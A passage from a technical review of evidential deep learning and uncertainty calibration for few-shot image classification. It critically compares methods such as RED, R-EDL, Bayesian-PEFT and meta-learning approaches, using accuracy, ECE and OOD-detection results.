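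More classes make the problem worse under the standard squared-error loss. For an example with no evidence, the factor that multiplies A′ is −0.34 in a 5-way task but only −0.02 in a 100-way task, because one more unit of evidence barely changes a probability of 1/100. Under the log loss, the factor is −0.8 in the 5-way task and −0.99 in the 100-way task, so the log loss is much safer with many classes.

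The KL penalty also grows with the number of wrong classes. Suppose every raw output starts at 0 and the activation is exponential, so each class starts with one unit of evidence. At full weight, the penalty lowers the outputs of the wrong classes with gradients that add up to 0.7 in a 5-way task and 14.5 in a 100-way task. The log loss raises the output of the labelled class with a gradient of only 0.4 in the 5-way task and 0.5 in the 100-way task. Because the features of different images overlap, lowering 99 outputs for one image tends to lower the correct outputs for others too.

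### Rewarding evidence for the right class

Pandey and Yu's remedy, which they call RED, adds a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cor}} = -\frac{N}{S}\,\log e_{\text{true}}$$

The weight N/S is the vacuity, which training treats as a constant when computing the gradient. If training also differentiated the weight, the term would discourage further evidence for the correct class once that evidence exceeded about 6 units in a 5-way task.

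The logarithm restores the gradient. The slope of −log e with respect to the raw output is −A′/A. For the exponential, A′ equals A, so the slope is exactly −1 however low the output falls. For softplus, it is −0.72 at an output of 0 and approaches −1 as the output falls. For ReLU, it is zero divided by zero at negative outputs, so the term can't restore the gradient. Multiplying the term by vacuity makes its gradient largest for examples with no evidence and small for those with plenty. In the table's row for outputs of −5, the term changes the exponential's gradient from −0.005 to −1.0. With a Dirichlet strength of 45 in a 5-way task, it adds only −0.11.

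The same group later generalised the method under the name GRED. The new term is −(N/S)·o when the labelled class's raw output o is negative, and zero otherwise. Its slope is the same for softplus and the exponential, and with the exponential it becomes zero once the class has one unit of evidence. The cut-off partly addresses the concern of Tang and colleagues about unrestrained evidence for the labelled class. In Tang and colleagues' own version, the last layer computes each raw output from the cosine of the angle between the image's features and a learned vector for the class, so for given settings the output has both a lower and an upper limit.

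Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression*, found the same vanishing gradient in regression, where the network predicts a number and its uncertainty. They also added a term that restores the gradient, but weighted it by the size of the prediction error instead of by vacuity. Their term therefore doesn't push for more evidence on examples the network already predicts correctly, whereas a vacuity-weighted term does, and it also pushes for more evidence on examples with wrong labels.

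To see how many examples the term recovers, Pandey and Yu trained networks on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with the KL penalty at full weight. They counted the training images with a vacuity of at least 0.99:

| Activation | Images with almost no evidence | Test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 50,000 | 1.0 |
| Softplus | 29,483 | 37.6 |
| Exponential | 48,318 | 2.6 |
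| Exponential with the new term | 30 | 68.6 |

The exponential does far worse than softplus here, contrary to the general recommendation, probably because its steep slope also magnifies the gradient of the KL penalty. For a single wrong class with 100 units of evidence in a 100-way task, that gradient is about 0.5 with softplus and 49 with the exponential. When the penalty was removed, the exponential reached 76.25% accuracy without the new term and 76.26% with it, compared with 75.67% for an ordinary softmax network. The new term therefore mainly offsets the accuracy lost to the KL penalty.

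### Accuracy on few-shot tasks

The same pattern appears in Pandey and Yu's few-shot test on *mini*-ImageNet, where softmax got 57.9% with one example per class and 76.9% with five. All the evidential networks used the log loss:

| Examples per class | KL weight | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with the new term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 38.8 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 56.3 |
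| 1 | 0.1 | 31.2 | 48.9 | 56.4 | 58.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 20.0 | 43.8 | 27.4 | 54.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 52.7 | 67.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 44.0 | 66.1 | 74.1 | 76.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 20.0 | 62.0 | 34.0 | 72.3 |

Without a penalty, the term slightly lowers accuracy. It adds 1.6 to 2 points when the penalty has a weight of 0.1, and 27 to 38 points when the penalty has full weight. Its best results only match softmax at one shot and fall just short of it at five. The test may also be weak evidence about the effect of losing support images. The method that Pandey and Yu adapted usually learns its features from the many images of the base classes, then assigns queries to the nearest class mean. If the evidential version works the same way, the lost examples were base-class images rather than support images.

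The later GRED experiments trained directly on the few labelled examples. They used visual prompt tuning, which keeps a large pre-trained image network frozen and trains a few extra input vectors and a final classifier. The tasks had all 100 CIFAR-100 classes, so there were 100 or 500 training images, and the KL weight was 1. The hybrid activation in the table is exponential for negative outputs and linear for positive ones. Each cell gives accuracy without and with the new term, averaged over three runs:

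| Activation | 100-way 1-shot | 100-way 5-shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 1.0 (no version with the term) | 1.0 (no version with the term) |
| Softplus | 38.9 → 46.6 | 47.9 → 74.1 |
| Hybrid | 36.8 → 45.9 | 49.4 → 76.1 |
| Exponential | 37.5 → 46.5 | 49.1 → 77.0 |

ReLU never did better than chance. For the other activations, adding the term gains 8 to 9 points with one example per class and 26 to 28 with five. These gains all exceed the variation between runs, which was up to about 6 points. The exponential network without the term did only slightly better with five examples per class than it did with the term and one example. Without the term, most of the extra labels didn't help, as would be expected if training ignored many of the images.

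The choice of activation made little difference once ReLU was excluded, which fits the nearly identical slopes of softplus and the exponential at low evidence. But these comparisons used a KL weight at which evidential networks had already failed on the full dataset. They show that the term makes training work under a strong penalty, but without a softmax baseline they don't show whether the result is better than ordinary prompt tuning.

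Dropping the penalty would be simpler, but it may make vacuity less useful. Hayta and colleagues tested this on recordings of 30 spoken words, using a softplus network and a threshold that made 99.9% of the accepted predictions correct. When they used vacuity to decide which predictions to accept, the network correctly classified 47% of all recordings without the penalty and 82% with it. An ordinary softmax network reached 88% when they used entropy instead. Someone who doesn't specifically need vacuity therefore has little reason to use a strong penalty or a term to repair its effects.

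### Ranking and calibration

With the term, vacuity separates reliable few-shot predictions from unreliable ones. In the 100-way 1-shot task, accepting only queries with a vacuity of 0.6 or less raised accuracy from just under 50% to more than 90%. But this threshold rejects many queries. The network answered only 46.5% of all queries correctly, so at most 52% can be accepted if accuracy on them is to reach 90%.

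The evidence that the term improves the ranking itself is weaker. For exponential networks trained on all of CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy on the most confident fifth of predictions from 99.2% to 99.4% but lowered it on the most confident half from 96.5% to 96.4%. OOD detection improved more in the few-shot setting. With five examples per class and house numbers as the OOD inputs, a KL weight of 1 raised AUROC from 0.633 to 0.882. That test used the highest class probability as its score, so the gain doesn't show that vacuity became more informative. Pandey and Yu's earlier test on the full dataset did use vacuity, and there the term raised AUROC only from 0.880 to 0.883.

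The group measured ECE on the full CIFAR-100 dataset but did not report it for the few-shot tasks. For most KL weights, the term changed ECE little, and the networks with and without it both became more under-confident as the weight rose. At a weight of 1, the network with the term had an accuracy of about 70% and an ECE of 26.4. Without the term, ECE was only 1.6, but accuracy was 34.3%. This low ECE does not mean the classifier was useful, because it gave nearly equal probabilities to all 100 classes on many images.

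The few-shot networks used the same KL weight and may also be under-confident. In a 100-way task, a query with a vacuity of 0.6 has a confidence of at most 0.41, even if all its evidence is for one class. More than 90% of the predictions accepted at a vacuity threshold of 0.6 were correct, so their confidence was far too low unless most of them had much lower vacuity.

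## How much should the prior count against the evidence?

A strong prior keeps confidence low even when a network produces a lot of evidence. At a vacuity of 0.6 in a 100-way task, the prior counts for 100 units and the evidence for only about 67. Two ways to raise confidence are to lower the prior weight and to replace the equal base rates with unequal ones that favour the classes with more evidence. Researchers have tried both on few-shot tasks. Each method adds a number that someone has to choose, like a temperature.

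### A hundred units of evidence, a hundred classes

With equal base rates, let w = W/N be the part of the prior weight that each class receives. The probability of class k is

$$\hat p_k = \frac{e_k + w}{\sum_j e_j + N w}$$

Standard evidential learning sets w to 1, so the total prior weight W equals the number of classes. Chen and colleagues object to this with the example of a network that assigns 100 units of evidence to one of 100 classes and none to the others. That class gets a probability of only 101/200, or 0.505. With one tenth of the prior weight, it gets 100.1/110, or 0.91.

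The prior weight determines how far confidence depends on the amount of evidence. At W = 0 only the shares matter, so 4 units for a single class produce the same certainty as 4,000. As W grows, every probability moves towards 1/N. In a 5-way task, the leading class gets these probabilities:

| Evidence | W = 0 | W = 1 | W = 5 | W = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
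| (40, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| (30, 10, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| (20, 20, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Lowering the prior weight W changes confidence most on queries with little evidence. It cannot raise confidence above the leading class's share of the evidence, so confidence hardly changes when the evidence is split between classes.

Training sets the scale of the evidence, which makes the 100-way example seem less strange. Multiplying w and all the evidence by the same number leaves every probability unchanged, so a network with w = 1 that outputs 1,000 units of evidence gives the same 0.91 as one with w = 0.1 that outputs 100. w would make no difference if the loss depended only on the probabilities and the network could scale its evidence freely. In practice, it matters because softplus outputs don't scale this simply, training stops after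 a limited number of steps, and the KL and Fisher terms depend on the absolute amount of evidence.

### R-EDL on few-shot tasks

R-EDL, proposed by Chen and colleagues, tunes w and drops the variance term from the loss but keeps the KL penalty. As defined, it has no Fisher terms. However, according to an appendix to the paper, the few-shot experiments applied both changes to I-EDL because this gave better results. The few-shot version of R-EDL therefore contains the Fisher terms, so its close match with I-EDL is not evidence that they are unnecessary.

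The experiments use the *mini*-ImageNet tasks and bird photographs from the I-EDL tests. Chen and colleagues chose w on the validation classes. Each arrow in the table goes from I-EDL to R-EDL, and the OOD score is the Dirichlet strength:

| Task | Chosen w | Total weight W | Accuracy (%) | OOD AUPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-way 1-shot | 0.7 | 3.5 | 63.82 → 63.93 | 74.76 → 74.84 |
| 5-way 5-shot | 0.2 | 1.0 | 82.00 → 81.85 | 82.48 → 84.22 |
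| 5-way 20-shot | 0.3 | 1.5 | 88.12 → 88.74 | 85.40 → 85.57 |
| 10-way 1-shot | 0.8 | 8.0 | 49.37 → 50.02 | 71.95 → 73.08 |
| 10-way 5-shot | 0.6 | 6.0 | 67.89 → 70.51 | 82.29 → 83.37 |
| 10-way 20-shot | 0.7 | 7.0 | 78.59 → 79.79 | 82.52 → 82.72 |

OOD detection improves by 1 to 2 points in three tasks and by 0.2 or less in the others. When the highest probability is the score, R-EDL's AUPR for separating right from wrong answers is slightly below I-EDL's in five of the six tasks. The chosen weights are all below the standard value of 1 but follow no obvious rule. In the 5-way tasks, w falls from 0.7 for 1-shot to 0.2 for 5-shot, then rises to 0.3 with 20 examples.

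An ablation on the 10-way 5-shot task shows what each change contributes:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | OOD AUPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard evidential loss | 62.50 | 76.28 |
| I-EDL | 67.89 | 82.29 |
| Only the variance term dropped | 70.77 | 82.89 |
| Only the prior weight tuned | 69.97 | 82.25 |
| Both changes (R-EDL) | 70.51 | 83.37 |

All three variants improve OOD detection by 6 points or more over the standard loss, but 6 of those points come from the Fisher terms in I-EDL, which the variants build on. Compared with I-EDL, dropping the variance term adds 0.6 points, tuning the weight alone adds nothing, and doing both adds 1.1. The changes improve accuracy more, by 2 to 3 points in all three variants.

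On CIFAR-10, where R-EDL starts from the standard loss, accuracy changed little for values of w from 0.06 to 0.5, staying between 90.0% and 90.2%. It was 88.5% at the standard value of 1 and 83.1% at 0.01.

Chen and colleagues also measured calibration on CIFAR-10, though not on the few-shot tasks. ECE was 20.08 for the standard loss, 39.96 for I-EDL and 3.48 for R-EDL. An ordinary network with temperature scaling had a lower ECE still, at 1.06. The I-EDL result confirms that its loss causes severe under-confidence. *GEM-FI* reported a similar figure for I-EDL, but that figure is less reliable.

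They present both changes as remedies for over-confidence, which does not fit these measurements well. The standard network misclassified 16.45% of the images, so over-confidence can explain at most 16.45 of its 20.08 points of ECE. Some of the ECE must come from under-confidence, and probably most of it does. A lower prior weight raises confidence for a given amount of evidence, so R-EDL's good ECE probably comes from correcting under-confidence.

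### Removing the KL penalty as well

In Re-EDL, the successor to R-EDL, Chen and colleagues remove the KL penalty too. They object that it suppresses evidence for wrong classes on every training example, including those the network classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, they measured the average evidence with and without the penalty:

| Method | KL penalty | Right class | Wrong classes | OOD inputs | Mean OOD AUPR |
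| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard loss | yes | 283 | 1.7 | 29 | 82.32 |
| Standard loss | no | 1,123 | 49 | 471 | 84.50 |
| Re-EDL | yes | 70 | 0.6 | 10 | 83.73 |
| Re-EDL | no | 830 | 32 | 302 | 85.46 |

The first and third rows fit the point about scale, since the network needed only a quarter of the evidence for the right class with a lower prior and no variance term. In the second row, OOD inputs received 471 units of evidence on average. This corresponds to a vacuity of about 0.02, which would normally mean that the network had plenty of evidence about them, yet OOD detection was better than with the penalty. Evidence still ranked the inputs usefully, even though its absolute amount meant little.

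Without the variance and KL terms, the loss is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Two outputs with the same probabilities have the same loss, however much evidence they contain, so the loss does not reward the right width for the Dirichlet distribution. The model is then an ordinary classifier whose final step uses softplus plus a constant instead of the exponential. Chen and colleagues regard this step as the essential part of evidential learning. In their tests, using it in place of softmax in ordinary losses improved OOD detection by more than 4 points. On few-shot tasks, however, Re-EDL did not improve on R-EDL.

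A tuned prior also changes the definition of vacuity. The R-EDL paper kept N/S, which gives a query with no evidence a vacuity of 10 when w is 0.1, although vacuity cannot exceed 1. Re-EDL uses W/S, which gives the correct value of 1. The choice does not affect OOD rankings when the number of classes and w are fixed.

### A bound that favours one unit per class

Tang and colleagues instead call w = 1 the theoretically optimal choice. Their method, VI-EDL, derives an evidential loss from variational inference, a way of approximating Bayesian calculations that are too hard to do exactly. It starts from a Dirichlet prior with w units per class, so α = e + w. They prove a generalisation bound, which limits the loss on new data to the training loss plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples and grows with the total prior weight. Because they require w to be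 at least 1, the bound is tightest at w = 1.

The requirement excludes every value that R-EDL selected, so the proof can't show that those values are worse. The bound limits a loss made up of squared error, variance and a KL penalty. Lowering this bound does not imply better calibration, because squared error also depends on accuracy. The training loss also changes with w, so the extra term alone can't determine the best prior.

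The bound is also far too loose to guide a few-shot user. The expected squared error can never exceed 2, but for a 5-way 1-shot task with a vacuity of at least 0.1 and a KL weight of 0.1, the bound's extra term is about 109, multiplied by the size of the features, the norms of the network's weights and an unspecified constant.

Even the bound's growth with the prior is doubtful. It comes from a cap on the total evidence, and this cap is proportional to W if the lowest permitted vacuity is fixed. In the proof, Tang and colleagues divide the network's outputs by the cap and later multiply by it, so it should cancel, but the final bound keeps only the multiplication. Without this extra factor, the prior appears only in terms that shrink as w grows, and the same argument would favour a stronger prior.

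The experiments do not show how much the prior should count, because they vary the KL weight and the design of the last layer but not the prior. VI-EDL detected OOD inputs better than Re-EDL on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 89.7 over three datasets, compared with 88.3. The experiments include no ECE results or few-shot tests.

### Accurate classifiers with almost no confidence

In *Be Confident in What You Know* (2024), Pandey, Pyakurel and Yu measured calibration with few labels. They used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. The network was pretrained on a large labelled dataset, and they adapted it by visual prompt tuning to 1 to 20 examples per class. One version had a softmax output, and the other was evidential, with the exponential activation, a KL penalty and the vacuity-weighted term from RED.

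On CIFAR-100, both versions were accurate but badly calibrated:

| Examples per class | Evidential accuracy (%) | ECE, softmax | ECE, evidential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51.1 | 39.3 | 49.9 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 49.4 | 62.0 |
| 5 | 77.6 | 51.7 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 81.6 | 50.1 | 76.5 |
| 20 | 83.1 | 48.7 | 78.2 |

Reliability diagrams for the 1-shot networks show that nearly all of this calibration error is under-confidence. With 20 examples, the evidential network was right 83% of the time, and if its error was also under-confidence, its average confidence was only about 5%. With one example, its average confidence was about 1.2%, barely above the 1% that equal probabilities would give. ECE rose with more examples because accuracy improved much faster than confidence.

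The KL penalty causes much of the difference between the two versions. The results in the table come from the penalty weights with the best accuracy. Without a penalty, the evidential network's ECE was 40.4 with one example per class and 48.3 with 20, about the same as for softmax. With 20 examples, a penalty weight of 10 raised accuracy from 82.1% to 83.1% but added 30 points to ECE.

The softmax version has no such penalty, so its under-confidence needs another explanation. Pandey and colleagues suggest that knowledge from pre-training outweighs the few new examples, much as an expert becomes cautious outside their own field. But the network was still under-confident with 500 images per class, the whole CIFAR-100 training set, so a shortage of labels can't be the main cause. How the network is adapted seems to matter more. When they trained all of its parameters on one example per class,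 it became over-confident and its accuracy fell to 25.8%. Prompt-tuned CIFAR-100 classifiers built on CLIP, a vision-language model, had much lower ECEs.

Methods that correct over-confidence can make under-confidence worse. Averaging over plausible values of the last layer's weights raised ECE from 39.3 to about 47.5 in the 1-shot task, as expected if averaging spreads out probabilities that are already too flat.

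Pandey and colleagues used the evidential version to look for the reason. For a typical CIFAR-100 test image, the right class had the most evidence, but confidence was 0.025 and vacuity was 0.875. They conclude that the network identifies the right class but assigns it too little evidence. To support this, they point to low dissonance and prove that the belief in wrong classes is at least half the dissonance. This inequality can't show that a network is accurate, because low dissonance is compatible with any amount of belief in wrong classes. For example, a query whose only evidence is 40 units for one wrong class has zero dissonance. Dissonance also can't exceed one minus the vacuity, so it must be low when there is hardly any evidence.

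The same image shows why a smaller prior weight would not be enough. Its vacuity implies about 14 units of evidence in total, and the right class has slightly less than 2 of them. Even with a prior weight of zero, confidence in the right class would rise only to about 0.13, because the evidence is spread too thinly over 100 classes. The correction therefore also has to change how the evidence is divided among the classes.

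### Base rates computed from the evidence

The method that Pandey and colleagues propose, Bayesian-PEFT, does this by replacing the equal base rates with

$$\chi_k = \left(\frac{e_k - e_{\min}}{e_{\min}}\right)^m, \qquad \alpha_k = e_k + W\chi_k$$

where $e_{\min}$ is the smallest evidence for any class on that query, W is the number of classes and m is an exponent of at least 1. For a 5-way query with evidence (4, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the results are:

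| Base rates | Dirichlet parameters | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | (5, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.43 |
| New rule, m = 1 | (39, 6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.84 |
| New rule, m = 2 | (249, 6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.97 |

A class with more evidence always gets a larger $\chi_k$, so the ranking of the classes and the accuracy stay the same. Pandey and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two largest Dirichlet parameters never shrinks. A larger gap doesn't guarantee higher confidence, because their total also grows. But the leading class's share of the $\chi_k$ is at least its share of the evidence, which is at least 1/N. So when m is at least 1, the rule never lowers confidence, which means it can correct under-confidence but not over-confidence.

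The new values are not proper base rates, because they don't sum to one. In the example they sum to 8 with m = 1 and to 50 with m = 2. Multiplying these sums by W = 5 gives the prior a weight of 40 or 250 units, against 6.5 units of evidence. Dividing the $\chi_k$ by their sum would give proper base rates, but the prior weight would then have to change from query to query to give the same result.

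They are also not prior in the ordinary sense, because the rule computes them from the network's evidence about the query and so counts that evidence a second time, in exaggerated form. With m = 2, vacuity computed as N/S would fall from 0.43 to 0.02, although the network's evidence is unchanged. How much the rule exaggerates also depends on the least likely class. If the last value in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.1, confidence at m = 1 drops from 0.84 to 0.70, even though a rival class has lost evidence.

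The rule is easier to understand as a form of temperature scaling. With the exponential activation, $e_k = \exp(o_k)$, where $o_k$ is the raw output. If $e_{\min}$ is much smaller than the evidence for the leading classes, the terms with $\chi_k$ dominate and

$$\hat p_k \approx \frac{e_k^m}{\sum_j e_j^m} = \frac{\exp(m\,o_k)}{\sum_j \exp(m\,o_j)}$$

This is softmax with a temperature of 1/m, so m = 2 has roughly the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. Subtracting $e_{\min}$ sharpens the probabilities further when many classes have evidence close to the minimum.

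### Compared with temperature scaling

The rule reduced the evidential network's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 49.9 to 7.7 with one example per class, and from 78.2 to 3.1 with 20. It also reduced ECE on the other datasets. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, ECE fell from 84.6 to 2.5 with one example per class.

Pandey and colleagues compared it with three existing corrections on CIFAR-100. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never decreases from the stated confidence to the corrected one. Parameterised temperature scaling trains a small network to choose a separate temperature for each input. The ECEs are:

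| Method | 1 example | 2 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | 9.2 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Isotonic regression | 9.1 | 10.4 | 10.3 | 8.5 |
| Parameterised temperature scaling | 14.5 | 12.9 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Base-rate rule | 7.7 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Base-rate rule with ensemble | 6.7 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The base-rate rule and temperature scaling perform about equally well overall, as expected from their similar formulas. The base-rate rule is better by 1.5 points with one example and by 0.2 with ten, but worse by 0.6 with two and by 0.1 with five. Its results vary by 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs, and there is no such figure for temperature scaling. The more flexible corrections do worse in nearly every case, perhaps because they have more parameters to fit from the same few labels.

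Only the ensemble does better in every comparison. It averages three evidential networks that start from different random values and train with different KL weights. It also raises accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.6 to 2.5 points. On 5-way 1-shot tasks from *mini*-ImageNet, its accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 89.5% for the single softmax network, and its ECE was 6.5, compared with 41.8. Those tasks may have been easy for this backbone, because *mini*-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, whose labels are often used for pre-training, and the backbone may already have been trained on the test classes.

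Pandey and colleagues argue that different KL weights push the networks apart, like the repulsive force in Stein variational gradient descent, a method that keeps a set of models spread out. But that force depends on how close the models are to each other, while each KL penalty depends only on its own network. Pandey and colleagues did not test an ensemble with equal KL weights or one of temperature-scaled softmax networks, so the gain may come simply from averaging three networks.

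All these corrections need labels beyond the training examples. Pandey and colleagues chose m by grid search on a separate validation set with two labelled examples per class. On CIFAR-100 that is 200 labels, twice as many as the 1-shot network trained on. They describe the optimiser for the temperature but do not say which data they fitted it to. They most likely used the same validation set, which would make the comparison fair but would also mean that neither method works with only one label per class. A user with three labels per class could instead train on all of them. Training on two examples per class gave 65.5% accuracy, 14 points more than training on one, so holding two back for calibration sacrifices a lot of accuracy.

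Using a fixed exponent would avoid the need for extra labels. In a test of different exponents on CIFAR-100, m = 2 gave an ECE between 3 and 15 for every KL weight with 1 to 10 examples per class, far below the uncorrected values. With 20 examples, the same exponent made the networks over-confident and left an ECE of 16 to 20. The best setting listed for 20 examples had an ECE of 6.0, so the published 3.1 must come from an exponent between the listed values or from a different training run. A fixed exponent can thus remove most of the under-confidence, but a user would need labels to find out whether it had made the network over-confident.

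## Do methods that learn across many tasks give better-calibrated predictions?

Choosing an exponent or a temperature requires labelled examples that a user with a new few-shot task usually doesn't have. But labelled examples of other classes are often plentiful, and meta-learning turns them into thousands of practice episodes from which a model can learn how much weight to give a few examples. The resulting classifiers are often much better calibrated than one that uses only the support set, but most of this advantage disappears once the simpler classifier's temperature is fitted on the same kind of episodes.

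### What practice episodes teach

In each training episode, the model uses a support set to predict the labels of the queries. Training adjusts the model to lower its loss on those queries. Log loss penalizes a confident mistake far more than a less confident one, so the model can lower its loss by matching its confidence to its accuracy.

A method can also learn from practice episodes how widely the examples of a class typically scatter, which is hard to estimate from a single support set. In the earlier example of two classes on a line, the log loss on the queries is lowest at a temperature of 1 + 1/K if the class means vary widely between tasks.

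That temperature depends on K. A classifier that learns a temperature of 2 from one-shot episodes and keeps it for five-shot tasks will give a confidence of 0.73 when 0.84 is correct. Something similar may have happened to Meta-Baseline, a nearest-mean classifier that is trained on practice episodes after ordinary training. Linghu and colleagues tested it on *tiered*-ImageNet with Conv-4, a small four-layer backbone. Going from one to five examples per class raised accuracy from 51.2% to 68.6%, but also raised ECE from 8.1 to 25.3. If both errors are under-confidence, average confidence was 43% in both cases. The same calculation for *mini*-ImageNet gives 47% to 49% in both cases. The classifier apparently learned a level of confidence suited to one example and did not raise it when given five.

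### Adding the evidence of two networks

Linghu and colleagues' own method, Bayesian evidential learning, adds evidence from two networks. One is the pre-trained network, which stays fixed. The other starts as a copy of it and goes through the practice episodes. The evidence for class k is

$$e_k = \eta\, e_k^{P} + e_k^{M}$$

where P marks the pre-trained network, M marks the meta-trained one, and η sets how much the first counts. Suppose the pre-trained network gives a query evidence of (10, 5, 1, 1, 1), the meta-trained one gives (8, 1, 1, 1, 1), and η is 0.4. The sum is (12, 3, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4). Compared with the meta-trained network alone, confidence barely changes, from 0.53 to 0.54, but vacuity falls from 0.29 to 0.21.

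The justification for adding the two networks' evidence is the urn calculation, in which new observations add to prior knowledge. But the pre-trained network's evidence comes from the same query as the other network's, so it isn't prior knowledge. The networks also aren't independent, because one began as a copy of the other. Adding their outputs therefore partly counts the same evidence twice, and η can only discount the repetition.

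The loss also limits confidence. This version puts a KL penalty on every class, and the ideal output under it is 1/λ units of evidence for the labelled class. In a 5-way task, that means a confidence of 0.87 at λ = 0.04 and 0.77 at λ = 0.08, two of the values in the paper's sensitivity test. Changing λ therefore adjusts confidence partly as a temperature would.

The method improved calibration a lot for Meta-Baseline with Conv-4. On 5-shot tasks, ECE fell from 14.69 to 3.59 on *mini*-ImageNet and from 25.32 to 16.21 on *tiered*-ImageNet. The method made much less difference to DeepEMD, a stronger classifier that compares images patch by patch. ECE fell from 2.19 to 2.03 on *mini*-ImageNet, but rose from 3.65 to 3.78 on *tiered*-ImageNet and from 3.98 to 5.41 on FC100, a set of small photographs.

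It is also doubtful that learning to combine the evidence produced the gains. Linghu and colleagues compared their method with simply combining the two networks' outputs at test time, using a ResNet-12 backbone on 5-shot tasks. The simple combination had a lower ECE on *mini*-ImageNet (1.23 against 2.70) but a higher one on *tiered*-ImageNet (14.15 against 11.28). They did not include a temperature-scaled baseline, the natural comparison for an error that looks like uniform under-confidence.

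Other evidential work on meta-learning has had different aims. Pandey and Yu's *Multidimensional Belief Quantification for Label-Efficient Meta-Learning* (2022) uses vacuity and dissonance to choose which practice tasks to train on, to reduce the number of labels needed. Their *Evidential Conditional Neural Processes* (2023) adds an evidential output to neural processes to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Neural processes are networks that read a set of labelled examples and predict values at new points. *Uncertainty-Aware Few-Shot Image Classification* (2021), by Zhang, Lan and colleagues, presents a non-evidential method that treats the similarity between a query and a class as a distribution instead of a number. It trains a second network to estimate the distribution's spread, so that unreliable similarities count for less in the loss.

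### How doubt about a class widens a prediction

Bayesian methods keep a range of plausible classifiers and average their predictions, instead of having the network output an amount of evidence. Averaging lowers the confidence on queries where those predictions differ.

MetaQDA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, does this for the mean and spread of each class. Its prior, which practice episodes adjust, has a typical mean m, a typical scatter S, and two numbers, κ and ν, that set how many observations each of these counts for. With a single feature and K examples averaging $\bar x$, the update for a class is

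$$\kappa' = \kappa + K, \qquad \nu' = \nu + K, \qquad m' = \frac{\kappa m + K\bar x}{\kappa + K}$$

$$S' = S + \sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2 + \frac{\kappa K}{\kappa + K}(\bar x - m)^2$$

The class mean moves from m towards the examples, and moves further when there are more of them. Averaging over all plausible means and spreads then gives a t-distribution centred on m′, with ν′ degrees of freedom and a squared scale of

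$$\frac{\kappa' + 1}{\kappa'}\cdot\frac{S'}{\nu'}$$

The first factor accounts for uncertainty about the mean. If κ is 0, it equals 1 + 1/K, the same correction as in the example on the line. The shape of the t-distribution accounts for uncertainty about the spread, since its tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's when ν′ is small.

Take the settings from which Zhang and colleagues start training, which for one feature are m = 0 and κ = S = ν = 1, with one example of each class, at −1 and +1. The table compares the single best estimate of each class with the average:

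| Query | Confidence, best estimate | Confidence, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| +10 | above 0.9999 | 0.57 |

Correcting only for uncertain means left the classifier almost certain at +10. Under a t-distribution, the two classes become almost equally plausible far from all the data, so confidence falls towards 50%. With hundreds of features, this happens only much farther away, because the density falls far more steeply at first. Zhang and colleagues tested calibration and accuracy, but not whether the t-distribution helps detect OOD inputs.

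A Gaussian process applies the same idea to the classifier's raw outputs. It treats the output as an unknown function of the image, and assumes beforehand only that similar images have similar outputs. A kernel k measures the similarity of two images from their features, and practice episodes train the network that computes the features. With two classes, the variance of the output for a query $x_*$ is

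$$\sigma_*^2 = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^T\,(K_S + \Omega^{-1})^{-1}\,k_*$$

Here $k_*$ lists the query's similarities to the support images, $K_S$ holds the similarities among those images, and $\Omega^{-1}$ acts as noise in their labels. The first term is the variance before any labels are observed. The second is how much the support set reduces it, which is zero for a query that resembles none of the support images.

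A larger variance in the output lowers confidence even if the mean stays the same. An output of exactly 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.95. If the output has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, the average probability is 0.87, and with a variance of 16 it is about 0.75.

The formula requires numerical measurements with Gaussian noise, which class labels are not. Snell and Zemel therefore replace softmax with a product of pairwise comparisons between the correct class and each of the others, then attach to each comparison an extra random number from the Pólya-Gamma distribution. Once these numbers are known, each comparison behaves like a Gaussian measurement and the formula applies. The method alternates between drawing the extra numbers and drawing the outputs, for 50 rounds in each of 20 parallel runs, and averages the results. Their main kernel depends only on the angle between two feature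 vectors, so on the line it would treat a query at +10 exactly like one at +1.

Bayesian MAML extends the averaging to a network's weights. MAML learns starting weights from which one or a few training steps on a support set produce a good classifier. The Bayesian version adapts several copies of the network (20 in Snell and Zemel's tests) and uses a repulsive force to keep their weights apart. To save time, Snell and Zemel adapted only the last layer.

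The NIW-Meta method of Kim and Hospedales (2023), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Deep Few-Shot Meta Learning*, covers all the weights. It assumes that each task has its own network, with weights scattered around a common mean. In a practice episode, a few noisy training steps estimate the weight values that fit the task and their precision (one over the variance). The method then averages these values with the common mean, weighting each by its precision. For example, if the common mean of one weight is 0 with a precision of 4, and the episode's estimate is 2 with a precision of 1, the result is 0.4 with a variance of 0.2. If the estimate had a precision of 5, the result would be 1.11 with a variance of 0.11. At test time, NIW-Meta draws several networks from the range that fits the support set and averages their predictions.

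### The training objective matters more than the Bayesian part

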